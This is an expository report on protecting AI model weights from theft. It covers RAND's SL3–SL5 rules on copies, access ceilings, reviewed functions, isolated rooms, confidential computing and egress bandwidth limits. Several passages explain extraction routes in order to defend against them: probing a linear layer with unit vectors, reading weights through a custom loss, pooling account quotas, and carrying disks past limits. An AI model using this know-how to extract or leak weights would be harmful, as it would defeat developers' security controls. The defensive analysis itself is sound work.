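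That estimate is probably too low, because the copies that staff fail to declare also tend to be on disks the search does not reach. A security team can test the search more directly by planting harmless files, such as quantized and merged versions of a public model, on various disks and counting how many the search finds.

People may also hide a copy because they fear getting into trouble for it. RAND wants companies to make reporting a lost laptop easy and free of blame, and the same approach would suit an engineer who finds an old checkpoint in a home directory. If a company ignores such reports, its staff can turn to the Commission, which has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report suspected violations, as Gao (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

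None of these methods will find a copy on an external drive in somebody's desk drawer if that person wants to keep it secret. The company's best chance is to stop people from making such copies.

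## Allowing only a few authorized copies

A company can never finish searching for stray copies if everyone who works with the weights can make more. At SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, RAND recommends preventing most copies instead. The company decides in advance where its weights may be stored, and researchers work with them there.

### The rules at SL3

A company that follows the SL3 rules keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and the public service may each have a copy, but employees cannot add copies on their own. The machines that hold the weights may not run less secure software, and the company may not share those machines with other organizations, as cloud customers commonly do.

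Sometimes the company will need another full copy of the weights, for example when it opens a data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each request, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They would approve a fixed number of copies, all of which must stay within the access control system, and the company would monitor and record the copying.

The rules for the lowest and highest levels are very different.

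| | SL1 | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where weights may be | Mainly with ordinary cloud providers, but not only there | A small number of centrally managed locations | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
| What discourages extra copies | Trust that employees will keep sensitive data on company systems | Approval by several people, and interfaces that make copying hard | Approval by several people before anything leaves the isolated network |

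The sealed devices at SL5 would resemble hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that organizations use to store encryption keys. The devices would run and fine-tune the model, but nobody could read the weights out of them. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. It expected a company to need many of them to serve its customers, so a company at SL5 might well have more copies of the weights than one at SL3.

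SL3 also limits how many people may have each kind of access.

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a strict limit on output | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

Nobody keeps access permanently, and no outside service gets any. RAND gives no calculation for the three ceilings. Elsewhere it suggests, as an example, a limit of 50 accounts for the kind of access capped here at 100 people. The ceilings are presumably rough guesses at what a large developer could work within.

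### Limiting copies and limiting people

A company could have a single copy of its weights that 500 employees can read. Any of those employees, or an intruder who stole one of their passwords, could make a second copy in an afternoon. Another company could have 50 copies that only 20 people are allowed to use. It faces less risk from its own staff, but it has 50 places to defend against outsiders, and the administrators of the machines that store the copies may be able to read the weights too.

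The limit of 20 people also helps enforce the limit on copies. If only 20 people can make copies, the number of copies is unlikely to grow without anyone noticing.

The case for having few copies depends on three premises:

1. Each extra copy gives an attacker another way in.
2. A company cannot protect many copies equally well.
3. Researchers can do their work without copies of their own.

### Where an extra copy adds risk

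An extra copy gives an attacker another place to steal the weights from only if it is stored somewhere new. Suppose a central store holds 40 copies and three scratch disks hold one each. Deleting the scratch copies would leave a thief three fewer places to steal from, while deleting 39 of the 40 central copies would not make theft any less likely, because a thief who got into the store would still find the last one. It therefore makes sense for the SL3 rule to limit locations rather than files.

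Weights suit this approach better than most secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that research ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, while a company can centralize its weights on guarded servers. Keeping weights off laptops rules out whole categories of attack.

Copies of model weights are hard to protect equally when different people set them up. Someone has to install updates, review permissions and read the logs at every location, and a researcher who borrows a server for a week is unlikely to do all of this. It is much easier when one team runs identical machines, as a company with a popular model can do. The company has the weights on many servers at once, but it can give them all the same settings and update them together. A large collection of copies is therefore not always hard to protect equally, and the number of different set-ups is probably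 a better guide to the risk than the number of copies.

A company needs more than one copy because a mistaken command could erase a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a fire could destroy every copy in a building. A backup elsewhere adds little risk if the company encrypts it and stores the key separately, since someone who steals only the backup cannot read it. Copies in several data centres are riskier because the machines there have to decrypt the weights to use them. Even so, a company with three data centres and an offline backup would need only four locations, which seems to fit the SL3 rule.

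The approval rule is harder to apply to routine work. ByteDance's jobs rearranged checkpoints about 190 times a day, and no executive could approve that many copies individually. A company could instead have its approvers authorize a location once, along with the automated jobs that may write there. It could also use software that avoids writing the extra copy, as ByteDance's newer system does.

### Working through reviewed functions

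Whether researchers need private copies depends on what they can do with the central one. RAND argues that most uses of a model's weights do not require the ability to read all of them. It proposes several permitted interfaces, which let people work with the weights but make them hard to copy.

One of these is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as difficult to misuse. For ordinary use, a function accepts text and returns the model's next tokens or the scores behind them. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests a pair of functions that only trusted researchers may call. The two functions would work together as follows.

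1. The researcher sends embedding vectors, which are the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text inside the model.
2. The service runs the model and returns the results from its final layer.
3. The researcher's own code measures the error and calculates the gradient for the final layer.
4. The service passes this gradient backwards through the model and returns the gradient for the inputs.

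The researcher now knows how to change the input to reduce the error. This is enough to train, for example, a short sequence of vectors that steers the model when placed before a user's text. Changing the model's own weights would require a separate function that applies the update inside the service and keeps the result there.

Reviewing such functions is difficult because a function can reveal weights without ever returning a file of them. Suppose a service let researchers send any input x to a single layer that computes

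y = W · x

where W is the layer's weight matrix. An input with a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else returns the first column of W. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, just 8,192 requests would return all 67 million weights.

RAND warns that functions that look harmless can expose a model's weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, someone can call it until they have all of them. A function that runs the model with any loss function (the formula for the error) is just as dangerous, because an engineer could define the "error" as the value of a particular weight and read that value from the output.

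RAND cites researchers who extracted the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through the interface open to any customer. These matrices are only a small part of a model, but the result suggests that a review can make extraction slow and easy to notice without making it impossible.

### Working in an isolated room

Another permitted interface lets engineers run any code and look at any weight, but only inside a closed room. The company puts a copy of the weights on a computer or small network with no outside connection and disables USB, Bluetooth and everything else that could carry data. Security staff make sure no phone or storage device enters or leaves the room.

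This works because people can carry very little information in their heads or on paper. Someone who wrote down one weight per second, day and night, would need about 31,700 years to copy a trillion weights. The weak point is the search at the door, and RAND notes that it may become harder to be sure nobody is carrying a hidden device. The room is also expensive and difficult to scale. It needs its own copy of the weights, so it uses up one of the company's few locations.

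### One bug, two interfaces

Suppose an engineer has converted a secret model to 4 bits, and the new version gets arithmetic wrong far more often than the original.

With reviewed functions, the engineer sends the same hundred sums to both versions and compares the probabilities they give to each answer. This confirms the fault but does not locate it. The security team may already have approved a function that reports how much the two versions' activations differ in each layer. One request then returns 80 numbers, and the difference jumps at layer 41. The engineer then wants to inspect that layer's weights, but no approved function allows it. The engineer can either convert the layer again, which may not fix the fault, or request a new function and wait for the review.

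In the isolated room, the engineer loads both versions, finds layer 41 in the same way and displays its weights on the screen. The conversion tool has attached each block's scale to the wrong block. The engineer writes this on paper, leaves the room and corrects the tool. The job might take an afternoon if the room is free, both versions are already there and the engineer can manage without the internet.

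Reviewed functions are convenient for anticipated faults, and the room is better for other faults. If engineers keep going to the room to answer the same kind of question, the security team can write a function for it, which reduces demand for the room over time.

### Research software that needs the weights

The strongest objection to this approach comes from RAND itself, which concedes that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give users full access to the weights and so fit none of the interfaces it would permit. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its answers. If they and the engineers who debug models cannot use their normal tools, they have a strong reason to want private copies.

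The common tools were designed for full access, but much of the research does not need it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs researchers' code alongside a model on someone else's server. NNsight is a programming library, and NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a shared service with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

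1. The researcher writes code in the style of PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. In one example, the code sets three neurons in a Llama model to a high value.
2. NNsight does not run the code immediately. It records the operations as a graph and sends the graph to the server.
3. The server, which already has the model in memory, carries out the researcher's operations between the model's own.
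4. The server returns only the values that the researcher has marked for saving.

In the example, the change reverses the meaning of the model's output, so it writes something like "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher learns what the three neurons do without having the model on their own machine. The same method works for gradients, changes to weights and training loops. NNsight can also check locally whether the dimensions of the data fit together, so researchers can catch many mistakes before sending anything.

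Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a common interpretability experiment on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. When researchers used their own allocation of a computing cluster, larger models took longer to load. Working remotely through NDIF avoided this wait because the model was already loaded, though communication added a roughly constant delay. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, the remote method was faster as well as safer. These include the large models that a company most wants to protect.

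However, NDIF would not have kept a model secret in 2024. It hosted models with public weights, so it had no need to hide them. It gave each user a copy of the parameters, which prevented users from altering the shared model but not from reading it. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes admitting closed models later, with limits on how much data users can take out. Access to NDIF would then resemble the output-limited access that RAND caps at 100 people.

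At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has worked in a similar way for years. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal tool from 2021 that Anthropic's researchers use to inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs any code its users write, so two users cannot safely share one loaded model, and each needs a separate instance. Separate instances are expensive and put more copies of the weights in memory, but those copies stay on the cluster.

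The objection is therefore mostly about the effort of changing tools, which can be substantial because a team may have years of code written for a model on the local machine. Some work will also remain too unpredictable for any remote system. Even at SL5, RAND expected some interpretability research to need direct access to the weights, and it placed that research on an isolated network.

### Confidential computing

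Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. The processor keeps them in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's administrator cannot read. RAND recommends confidential computing from SL4 upwards, with an encryption key that the sealed area generates and never releases. Only code that the company has audited and signed may run there, and it may output nothing except the model's responses.

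The experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing. In mid-2024, though, RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for production on GPUs and lacked protection against physical attacks. Cloud providers have since started renting out GPUs that support it. Physical attacks are still a concern, because academic researchers showed in 2025 that inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory could extract secret keys from sealed areas.

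This technology makes each approved copy safer, because an intruder who takes over a server cannot simply copy the weights from its memory. It helps much less when an engineer has an unusual bug, because someone has to audit and sign any new code before it can run, and the wait is about as long as with reviewed functions.

### How many people need access

One of the sharpest disagreements among the experts was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts this number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

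A calculation supports the first group. Suppose one employee in a thousand would steal the weights in a given year if they could. If 500 employees are able to, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. If only 20 are able to, it is 2%. Nobody knows the real rate, and careful hiring may make it far lower, but as long as it is above zero, the risk grows with the number of people who could steal the weights. Having more such people also gives outside attackers more employees to trick, bribe or threaten.

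Restricting access to the weights does not reduce the amount of work that depends on them. If 20 people have access and 300 need results, the 20 will spend much of their time running other people's experiments. Their colleagues will be tempted to save any copy they can get, and an unauthorized copy is worse than an authorized one because its owner has a reason to hide it.

RAND suggests that better interfaces can reduce this conflict, which seems right. Hundreds of people could use reviewed functions while a few dozen work with the weights directly. The remaining disagreement would be about how many people need direct access. A company can largely settle that by counting, from its own records, how many employees used direct access in the past three months for something no reviewed function could do.

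Organizations will still have to judge whether limiting copies is worth the cost. In their 2026 study of how to protect research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether the benefit of strict measures justified the expense for a particular organization, though they generally did not deny either the expense or the need for security.

The limits also cover only people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access may pass restricted information to employees not entitled to it. If an AI agent can run any code on the weights, everyone who can instruct it also has some of that access, and a company should count them towards the limit.

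### UK Biobank's move to remote analysis

Health researchers have already been through a similar change. UK Biobank holds samples and health data from half a million British volunteers. According to Bio-IT World's *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (2024), in January 2022 it launched an online platform for analysing the data, but at first it still let researchers download data to their own institutions. It later made the platform the only source of new data, with limited exceptions, partly to control the data more securely. Existing projects could keep data they had already downloaded, but had to delete it when they ended.

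The Transmitter's *Data access changes to UK Biobank stir unease in neuroscientists* reported that researchers were worried about higher fees and more complicated logistics. Many institutions pay for their scientists' computing or run their own supercomputers, so laboratories had often needed to pay only for access to the data. Once they were no longer allowed to download the data, they could not analyze it on the computers they used for free.

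The platform did not end leaks. In April 2026, participants' data, with identifying details removed, appeared for sale on commercial websites overseas (Inoue and Viberg Johansson, *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, 2026). One of the sites was Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone that month. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, it blamed clear breaches of the agreement governing use of the data and acknowledged serious consequences for researchers.

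UK Biobank planned to start restoring access in September, but in mid-November Caixin still described the phased reopening as yet to come. UK Biobank extended every project by six months to make up for the disruption. According to its *UKB-RAP*, researchers would at first be unable to download even their results. Staff would then check a limited number of results by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. Only researchers and institutions that had met their obligations, including those on deleting data, would regain access.

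This record is mixed evidence for central storage. If the sellers had old downloads, the case shows how long copies made under looser rules can remain a danger. If they took the data from the platform, its restrictions failed. Nobody can count the leaks the platform prevented. The platform allowed UK Biobank to cut off everyone's access at once, which would have been impossible if all the data had been on researchers' own machines. But the shutdown also stopped the work of people who had done nothing wrong. An AI company would want to be able to suspend one team or one interface without halting all its research.

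Inoue and Viberg Johansson conclude that people must be overseen for as long as they use the data, not just vetted before they get access. The SL3 rule that permissions must be renewed periodically follows the same reasoning.

An AI company has an easier task than UK Biobank in two respects. Its researchers are employees who mostly work on its own network, while UK Biobank serves scientists around the world. Also, a single person's stolen health record can do harm, but a thief who gets 1% of a model's weights probably has nothing useful.

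### What developers have committed to

Public commitments by AI developers are less specific than RAND's rules. Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among the ASL-3 protections it announced in 2025. The European Code of Practice asks signatories to limit how many people can access unreleased weights through interfaces not hardened against copying.

Neither document sets a maximum number of people or copies. A company could comply whether 20 people or several hundred had direct access, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Developers could publish the number of people with direct access and of approved locations without identifying them, which would tell a thief very little.

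## Limiting how much data can leave

A company that keeps its weights in a few places can also cap how much data leaves those places in a given time. Security engineers call this an egress limit. Unlike approvals and reviewed functions, it applies no matter who sends the data or why, so it still holds if an intruder steals a researcher's password or a reviewed function has a flaw.

The principle is simple arithmetic. Let R be the most data that can leave per day, t the number of days, and S the model's effective size, meaning the smallest amount of data that would still give someone a useful version of the model. As long as

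R × t < S

the whole model cannot have left through the limited connections. With a limit of 1 GB a day and an effective size of 100 GB, an intruder who controlled every machine behind the limit for 90 days could send out at most 90 GB. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, put it in terms of a data centre that lets out only 10 GB: nobody can steal more than 10 GB of anything from it, whatever method they use.

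The argument has two premises:

1. Every copy of the weights is behind the limit.
2. The outputs that people need are much smaller than the weights.

A copy of the weights on a system that the limit doesn't cover can be transferred at the full speed of its network. If the useful outputs are as large as the weights, any limit that allows ordinary work also allows the weights to be sent out.

### Where to draw the boundary

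The boundary where the limit applies has to enclose every machine that loads the weights, along with its disks. If it enclosed only the controlled store, an evaluation server outside the store would have to load 2 TB of weights through the limit, which would take five and a half years at 1 GB a day.

A wide boundary helps greatly with stray copies. A forgotten checkpoint on a scratch disk inside the boundary can't leave any faster than the original, even if nobody has found or recorded it. But an intruder could still run it where it is.

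The drawback of a wide boundary is that more legitimate traffic crosses it, including logs, program code, test results and backups. RAND lets the company choose how wide to make the boundary. At SL4, the protected area can be a single device or a whole data centre. If it is a data centre, even the company's own offices count as outside.

A company with several sites has to decide whether they share one limit or each have their own, because RAND's wording doesn't specify. If 20 sites each held a copy and could each send out 5% of the model's size in a year, together they could send out the whole model. It seems safer to set one total and divide it among the sites.

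### RAND's limit for researchers

At SL3, RAND permits interfaces that limit output, alongside reviewed functions and the isolated room. Researchers may run any code they like on the weights, but the environment's total output per year must stay below a limit, such as 1% of the weights' size. In the setup RAND describes, researchers upload code and data to a server through one connection, which lets nothing out, and receive results through another at up to 400 KB an hour.

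Limiting how much data can leave gives researchers much more freedom than reviewed functions do. Nobody has to check in advance whether new code could reveal weights, because no code can send out more data than the connection allows.

RAND's illustrations do not all fit together, however. For a 1 TB model, the 1% ceiling is 10 GB a year.

| RAND's illustration | Output in a year | Share of a 1 TB model |
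|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% |
| "About 100 bits per second" | 0.4 GB | 0.04% |
| One researcher with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% |
| 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% |

RAND equates 400 KB an hour with 100 bits per second, but 400,000 bytes an hour is 400,000 × 8 / 3,600 = 889 bits per second. A speed of 100 bits per second would be about right for 400 kilobits an hour, so somebody probably confused bits with bytes. The error matters little because both speeds are well under the ceiling.

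The monthly quotas are a bigger problem. A single researcher who used the full quota would exceed the ceiling, and 50 would exceed it sixtyfold. RAND argues that stealing a model this way would take too long to be practical or useful. That is convincing for one researcher, who would need 83 years to take out 1 TB, but 50 accounts together would need only 20 months. The total matters because the limit is supposed to hold even against an intruder who controls everything behind it. To keep 50 accounts under the 1% ceiling, a company would have to limit each to about 17 MB a month, which is enough for more than 5,000 pages of plain text but not for much raw data.

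### Hardware limits at SL4

The SL3 limit covers only this interface. At SL4, RAND limits all continuous traffic out of the protected area, including the replies of a public service, and calls for hardware to enforce the limit. One way is to use cables with a low maximum data rate, which an intruder who takes over a server can't raise by changing its software settings.

For SL4, RAND gives an example limit of 5% of the weights' size per year and calls for more research to set the figure properly. For a 1 TB model, the limit would be 50 GB a year, or 137 MB a day, an average of 12.7 kilobits per second. That is about a quarter of the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. The percentage is higher than at SL3, presumably because the limit has to cover everything the company sends out.

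A slow cable is easy to trust but awkward to use because its speed is fixed. It takes about two seconds to send a 500-word answer at any hour, and capacity left unused overnight can't be used later. A device that counts the data and enforces a daily total would allow short bursts, but the company would then have to protect the counter. RAND's wider advice for SL4 suggests a way to do this, which is to route all outside connections through very simple, specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary programs.

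The company also needs to confirm that it has found every connection, because any amount of data could leave through a single unlimited one. RAND recommends having test software inside the protected area constantly try to reach the internet, so that the security team learns of any gap. A team should also look for gaps by hand.

### Effective size

A company that limits outgoing data to 1% of a model's size per year must first decide how to measure that size. RAND advises calculating it at 4 bits per weight, whatever format the company uses, since 4-bit versions work nearly as well. It also recommends assuming an even smaller size, partly because a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous by itself and partly because people will probably find ways to shrink models further. For example, it suggests assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory,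 and preferably less.

The result of that tenfold discount depends on the starting size. For a trillion-parameter model, a tenth of the 16-bit size is 200 GB, but a tenth of the 4-bit size is only 50 GB. The format a company uses to load its model should not affect how little data a thief needs, so the safer method is to divide the 4-bit size by ten. Research published in 2026 found that weights can be compressed much further than earlier estimates assumed, so even a tenfold discount may be too small.

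The next table applies RAND's limits to a model that takes up 1 TB at 4 bits and so has an effective size of 100 GB. It shows the worst case, in which all outgoing data is stolen weights.

| Limit | Time to send 100 GB | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 server, 400 KB an hour | 29 years | 285 years |
| SL3 ceiling, 1% a year | 10 years | 100 years |
| SL4 example, 5% a year | 2 years | 20 years |
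| SL3 quotas, 50 accounts with 1 GB a month | 2 months | 20 months |
| SL5 isolated network, 50 GB a month | 2 months | 20 months |

The SL5 limit of 50 GB is much looser than the SL4 limit because it supplements other checks, whereas the SL4 limit has to work without anyone looking at the data. At SL5, nothing leaves the isolated network RAND describes over a cable. Removals should be rare, several people must review and approve each one, and the data must travel encrypted on devices that hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

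A two-year margin also shrinks whenever someone finds a better way to compress weights. On the other hand, a model stolen over two years may be well behind the frontier by the time the last part arrives. That helps a company protecting a commercial lead more than one trying to contain a dangerous ability, which doesn't become safe with age.

### Research systems and public services

Rough public estimates are that OpenAI served about 1 TB of text a day in early 2026 and that Google served about 7 TB a day across all its data centres in mid-2025. A terabyte is more than 300 million answers of 500 words.

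At that rate, a public service sends out as much data as the whole 1 TB model every day, and as much as the model's effective size every 2.4 hours. RAND's SL4 example would limit the same company to about 46,000 answers a day, or one for every 7,300 it now sends. A 1 MB image uses as much of that limit as 330 answers.

Research is different because most results that researchers need to take away are small. The next table shows how long some typical results would take to leave RAND's example server.

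| Result | Approximate size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on 10,000 test questions | 10 KB | 1.5 minutes |
| A chart | 100 KB | 15 minutes |
| The model's full answers to 10,000 questions | 30 MB | 3 days |
| All layers' activations for a text of 1,000 tokens | 1.3 GB | 4.5 months |

(The last row assumes 80 layers with 8,192 activations each, at 16 bits.)

The limit would hardly affect an engineer who only wants to know whether a quantized model still does arithmetic, but an interpretability researcher could no longer save activations and study them on a laptop. The researcher would have to run the analysis where the model is hosted and take out only the conclusions, as with NNsight. RAND expects that companies will need to develop tools for this, including a way to stop researchers from accidentally using up a month's quota.

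Incoming data doesn't count towards the limit, so a researcher can upload a large set of test questions, and a customer can send a long document for a one-paragraph summary.

A company can therefore tightly limit how much data leaves the servers running a model that only its own staff use. After the model's public release, the same weights also run on servers with a much looser limit, so the tight limit on the research copy no longer adds much protection. Tight limits are most useful in the months before release, when researchers also make many of their copies.

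### From Greenblatt's proposal to Anthropic's controls

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 capping the total amount of data leaving the servers that run a model, so that an intruder with full control of them still could not send out the weights. Greenblatt argued that even a public service might fit under a useful cap if the company compressed the model's replies. Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had started to favour smaller models, though the long reasoning that newer models write before answering need not leave the servers or count toward the cap.

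Anthropic was an early adopter of limits on outbound data. In May 2025, it introduced more than 100 new security measures along with Claude Opus 4. These included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold weights, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Most of the main measures followed established practice at other security-conscious companies, but Anthropic called the bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental.

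Anthropic's aim is more modest than RAND's. It wants limits low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed. In the formula R × t < S, t is then the time the security team needs to detect and stop a theft, which could be hours or days instead of years. If the effective size is 100 GB and the limit is 20 GB a day, the team has five days. If serving customers requires a limit of 1 TB a day, the team has 2.4 hours. A team on duty around the clock could respond in that time, but only if it investigates quickly.

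This version needs good monitoring as well as a limit. RAND's SL3 rules already include automatic alerts for when traffic jumps or a model puts out a lot of text that no human could read. The team should also add up outgoing data over weeks and months, because the limit is meant to control the total.

Anthropic reports that its work on limiting outgoing data immediately improved its engineers' ability to detect and respond to attacks, because to set any limit they had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why. This investigation would probably also reveal some unmanaged copies of model weights, since a job that regularly sends terabytes to an unexpected server would be hard to miss.

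Outsiders cannot easily judge how much protection the controls give, because Anthropic has not published the limit, the effective size it assumes or how quickly it expects to respond. In 2025 it described low limits as something it would reach over time. Its standard at that level also does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company or by insiders who can get access to systems that process weights. A working limit would slow those attackers too, which is a good reason to keep lowering it.

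Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for moving weights to networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. It has since built prototype environments to test how much this isolation would reduce productivity, and it plans to run inference in isolated environments.

### Compressing the replies

Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied how far a company could shrink its legitimate output. They reason that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so compression should help the defender set a tighter limit.

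The basic method needs the same small language model on both sides of the boundary.

1. The large model writes a reply inside the boundary.
2. The small model reads the reply from the start and, before each token, estimates how likely every possible next token is.
3. The software encodes the actual token in about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the small model gave it. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 costs almost nothing.
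4. Outside the boundary, an identical small model makes the same estimates, which lets the software turn the bits back into the exact reply.

Suppose the small model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.25 and 0.99. Encoding them takes 1 + 0.15 + 2 + 0.01 bits, or about 3.2 bits in total. Without compression, they would take about 66 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Method | Kind of text | Compressed size as a share of the original |
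|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | Chatbot conversations | 18% |
| Small model with an adapter for the topic | Chatbot conversations | 10% |
| Small model alone | Answers to competition mathematics | 7.3% |
| Shorter rewrite, then compression | Answers to competition mathematics | 3.9% |

Rinberg and colleagues trained the adapters on different topics, and software picked one from the user's question alone. It chose the best-matching topic only 55% of the time, but the wrong adapters also helped. For the shorter rewrites, they asked the large model to restate its answer as briefly as possible. The user then gets the restated answer instead of the original, which may be fine for a sum but less so for an explanation to a student.

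At 10%, a terabyte of replies a day becomes 100 GB. It may become only half that, because the percentages are measured against text already stored as tokens, which take less space than ordinary characters. For the 1 TB model, the security team would have a day or two to respond instead of 2.4 hours. That is a real improvement for a company that relies on detection, but meeting RAND's 5% a year would require another 700-fold reduction.

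Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much more extreme method. A small model outside the boundary attempts a problem, then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution for the large model to answer. Each answer takes one bit. The small model doesn't have to send its questions, because an identical copy on the large model's side can generate the same ones. Ten bits are between 0.06% and 0.4% of a full reply.

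The experiment used Anthropic's Haiku as the small model and Opus as the large one. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, Haiku got 23% to 72% right on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones after Opus answered its questions. But Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions, getting about 19% to 67% right on the easier tests and 7% to 36% on the harder ones. On the competition mathematics test, where ten bits saved the most compared with a full reply, it did slightly better without Opus. Opus could also see the correct answers during the main tests, which it could not do in a real service. The result is better evidence for the value of checking one's work than for moving a large model's abilities through a narrow connection.

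All the methods that use a shared small model require both copies of it to produce exactly the same numbers, but different chips and software can give slightly different results. A tiny mismatch early in a reply can make the rest impossible to decode.

### Physical limits in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design centered on a physical limit on how much data can leave. The document is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from several leading developers contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

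The draft describes a company network with no outside connection. Smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside it contain the systems that work directly with the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, even to the rest of the isolated network. Researchers mostly work in that outer part, so a thief would have to get the weights past the limit and then out of the isolated network.

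Thiergart and colleagues say each company should choose a limit that makes theft infeasible within a period it considers acceptable, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They give no percentage. They acknowledge that this approach assumes models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that companies where this is not the case will need other controls.

They suggest several ways to stay within the limit. A system that needs a lot of data can move into the enclave, so its traffic never crosses the boundary. Software can remove the model's reasoning and pass on only the answer, or send a summary of many results instead of each one. In the most ambitious proposal, the strongest model sends out only a plan for an experiment, and a weaker model in the outer network writes the code and runs the experiment.

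Such a tight design makes sense partly because the draft is written for a company whose AI systems do most of its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the design hardly has to allow for the terabyte of daily replies.

Training across several sites is harder to accommodate. Each enclave must be in one building, and enclaves may not connect to each other directly. Machines that train a model together exchange gradients, which take up 2 TB for a trillion parameters at 16 bits each. Sending them once at 137 MB a day would take 40 years. Anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted disks, and the draft suggests that gradients could be exchanged this way once a day. It says that training over long distances may prove infeasible and lists the problem among its open questions. The problem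 would not affect a company that trains in one large data centre.

### The dispute over usefulness and cost

RAND reports "heated debate" among the experts it consulted about limits on how much data can leave. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and could be introduced without much disruption to legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

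Much of the disagreement may come from the experts having different systems in mind, though RAND does not record which systems each side was considering. An expert thinking of an evaluation server would correctly see small outputs and a huge file to protect. One thinking of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would also be right to see a limit so loose that the weights could leave in hours.

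How much a limit on outgoing data would disrupt research depends partly on each team's habits. It would have little effect on a team that already runs its analysis next to the model, but much more on a team that usually downloads raw data, which would probably ask for exceptions while it changed its tools. A company can roughly estimate this disruption before committing to a limit by recording a month of outgoing data from its research systems and checking how much would have exceeded the limit. If most of the excess comes from a few jobs, the company can move those jobs inside the boundary.

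The dispute over effectiveness also depends on effective size, the least data a capable thief would need to take. Nobody can measure this for certain, so a company has to guess, and new research on compression can make the guess wrong without anything changing on the company's own network. The monthly record won't show this, so it would be sensible to review the discount whenever such research appears.

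### What a limit does not reach

An egress limit does not affect copies that are already outside it, such as a 4-bit version on an engineer's laptop, a backup with another provider, or a copy that a business partner holds. It only makes it harder to take more copies. Before relying on a limit, a company has to search for existing outside copies and delete them or bring them inside.

The limit is very effective against new copies of large files. At 137 MB a day, RAND's SL4 rate for a 1 TB model, an engineer would need ten years to copy a trillion-parameter model to a laptop. Smaller files can be copied out much sooner.

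| File | Size | Time at 137 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 500 GB | 10 years |
| 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 35 GB | 8 months |
| 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 26 days |
| Rank-16 adapter | 168 MB | 29 hours |

These times are for the full files, with no discount for effective size. A company could set a tighter limit for its small models, but letting out only 5% of a 3.5 GB model a year would allow just 480 KB a day, or about 160 answers, and a system that can send so little is hardly worth running. RAND warns that limiting output may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous. Small models and adapters need protection that doesn't depend on their size, such as encryption and strict control over who can read them.

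Disks that people carry out by hand also bypass the limit. A single 2 TB drive holds as much data as the SL4 connection for a 1 TB model would let out in 40 years. RAND's SL4 rules keep phones, laptops and storage devices away from the machines that hold weights, and guards watch every entrance. The draft SL5 standard makes hand-carried disks a normal way to move large files, so a company that follows it needs firm rules about who may fill a disk, who travels with it, and when somebody wipes it.
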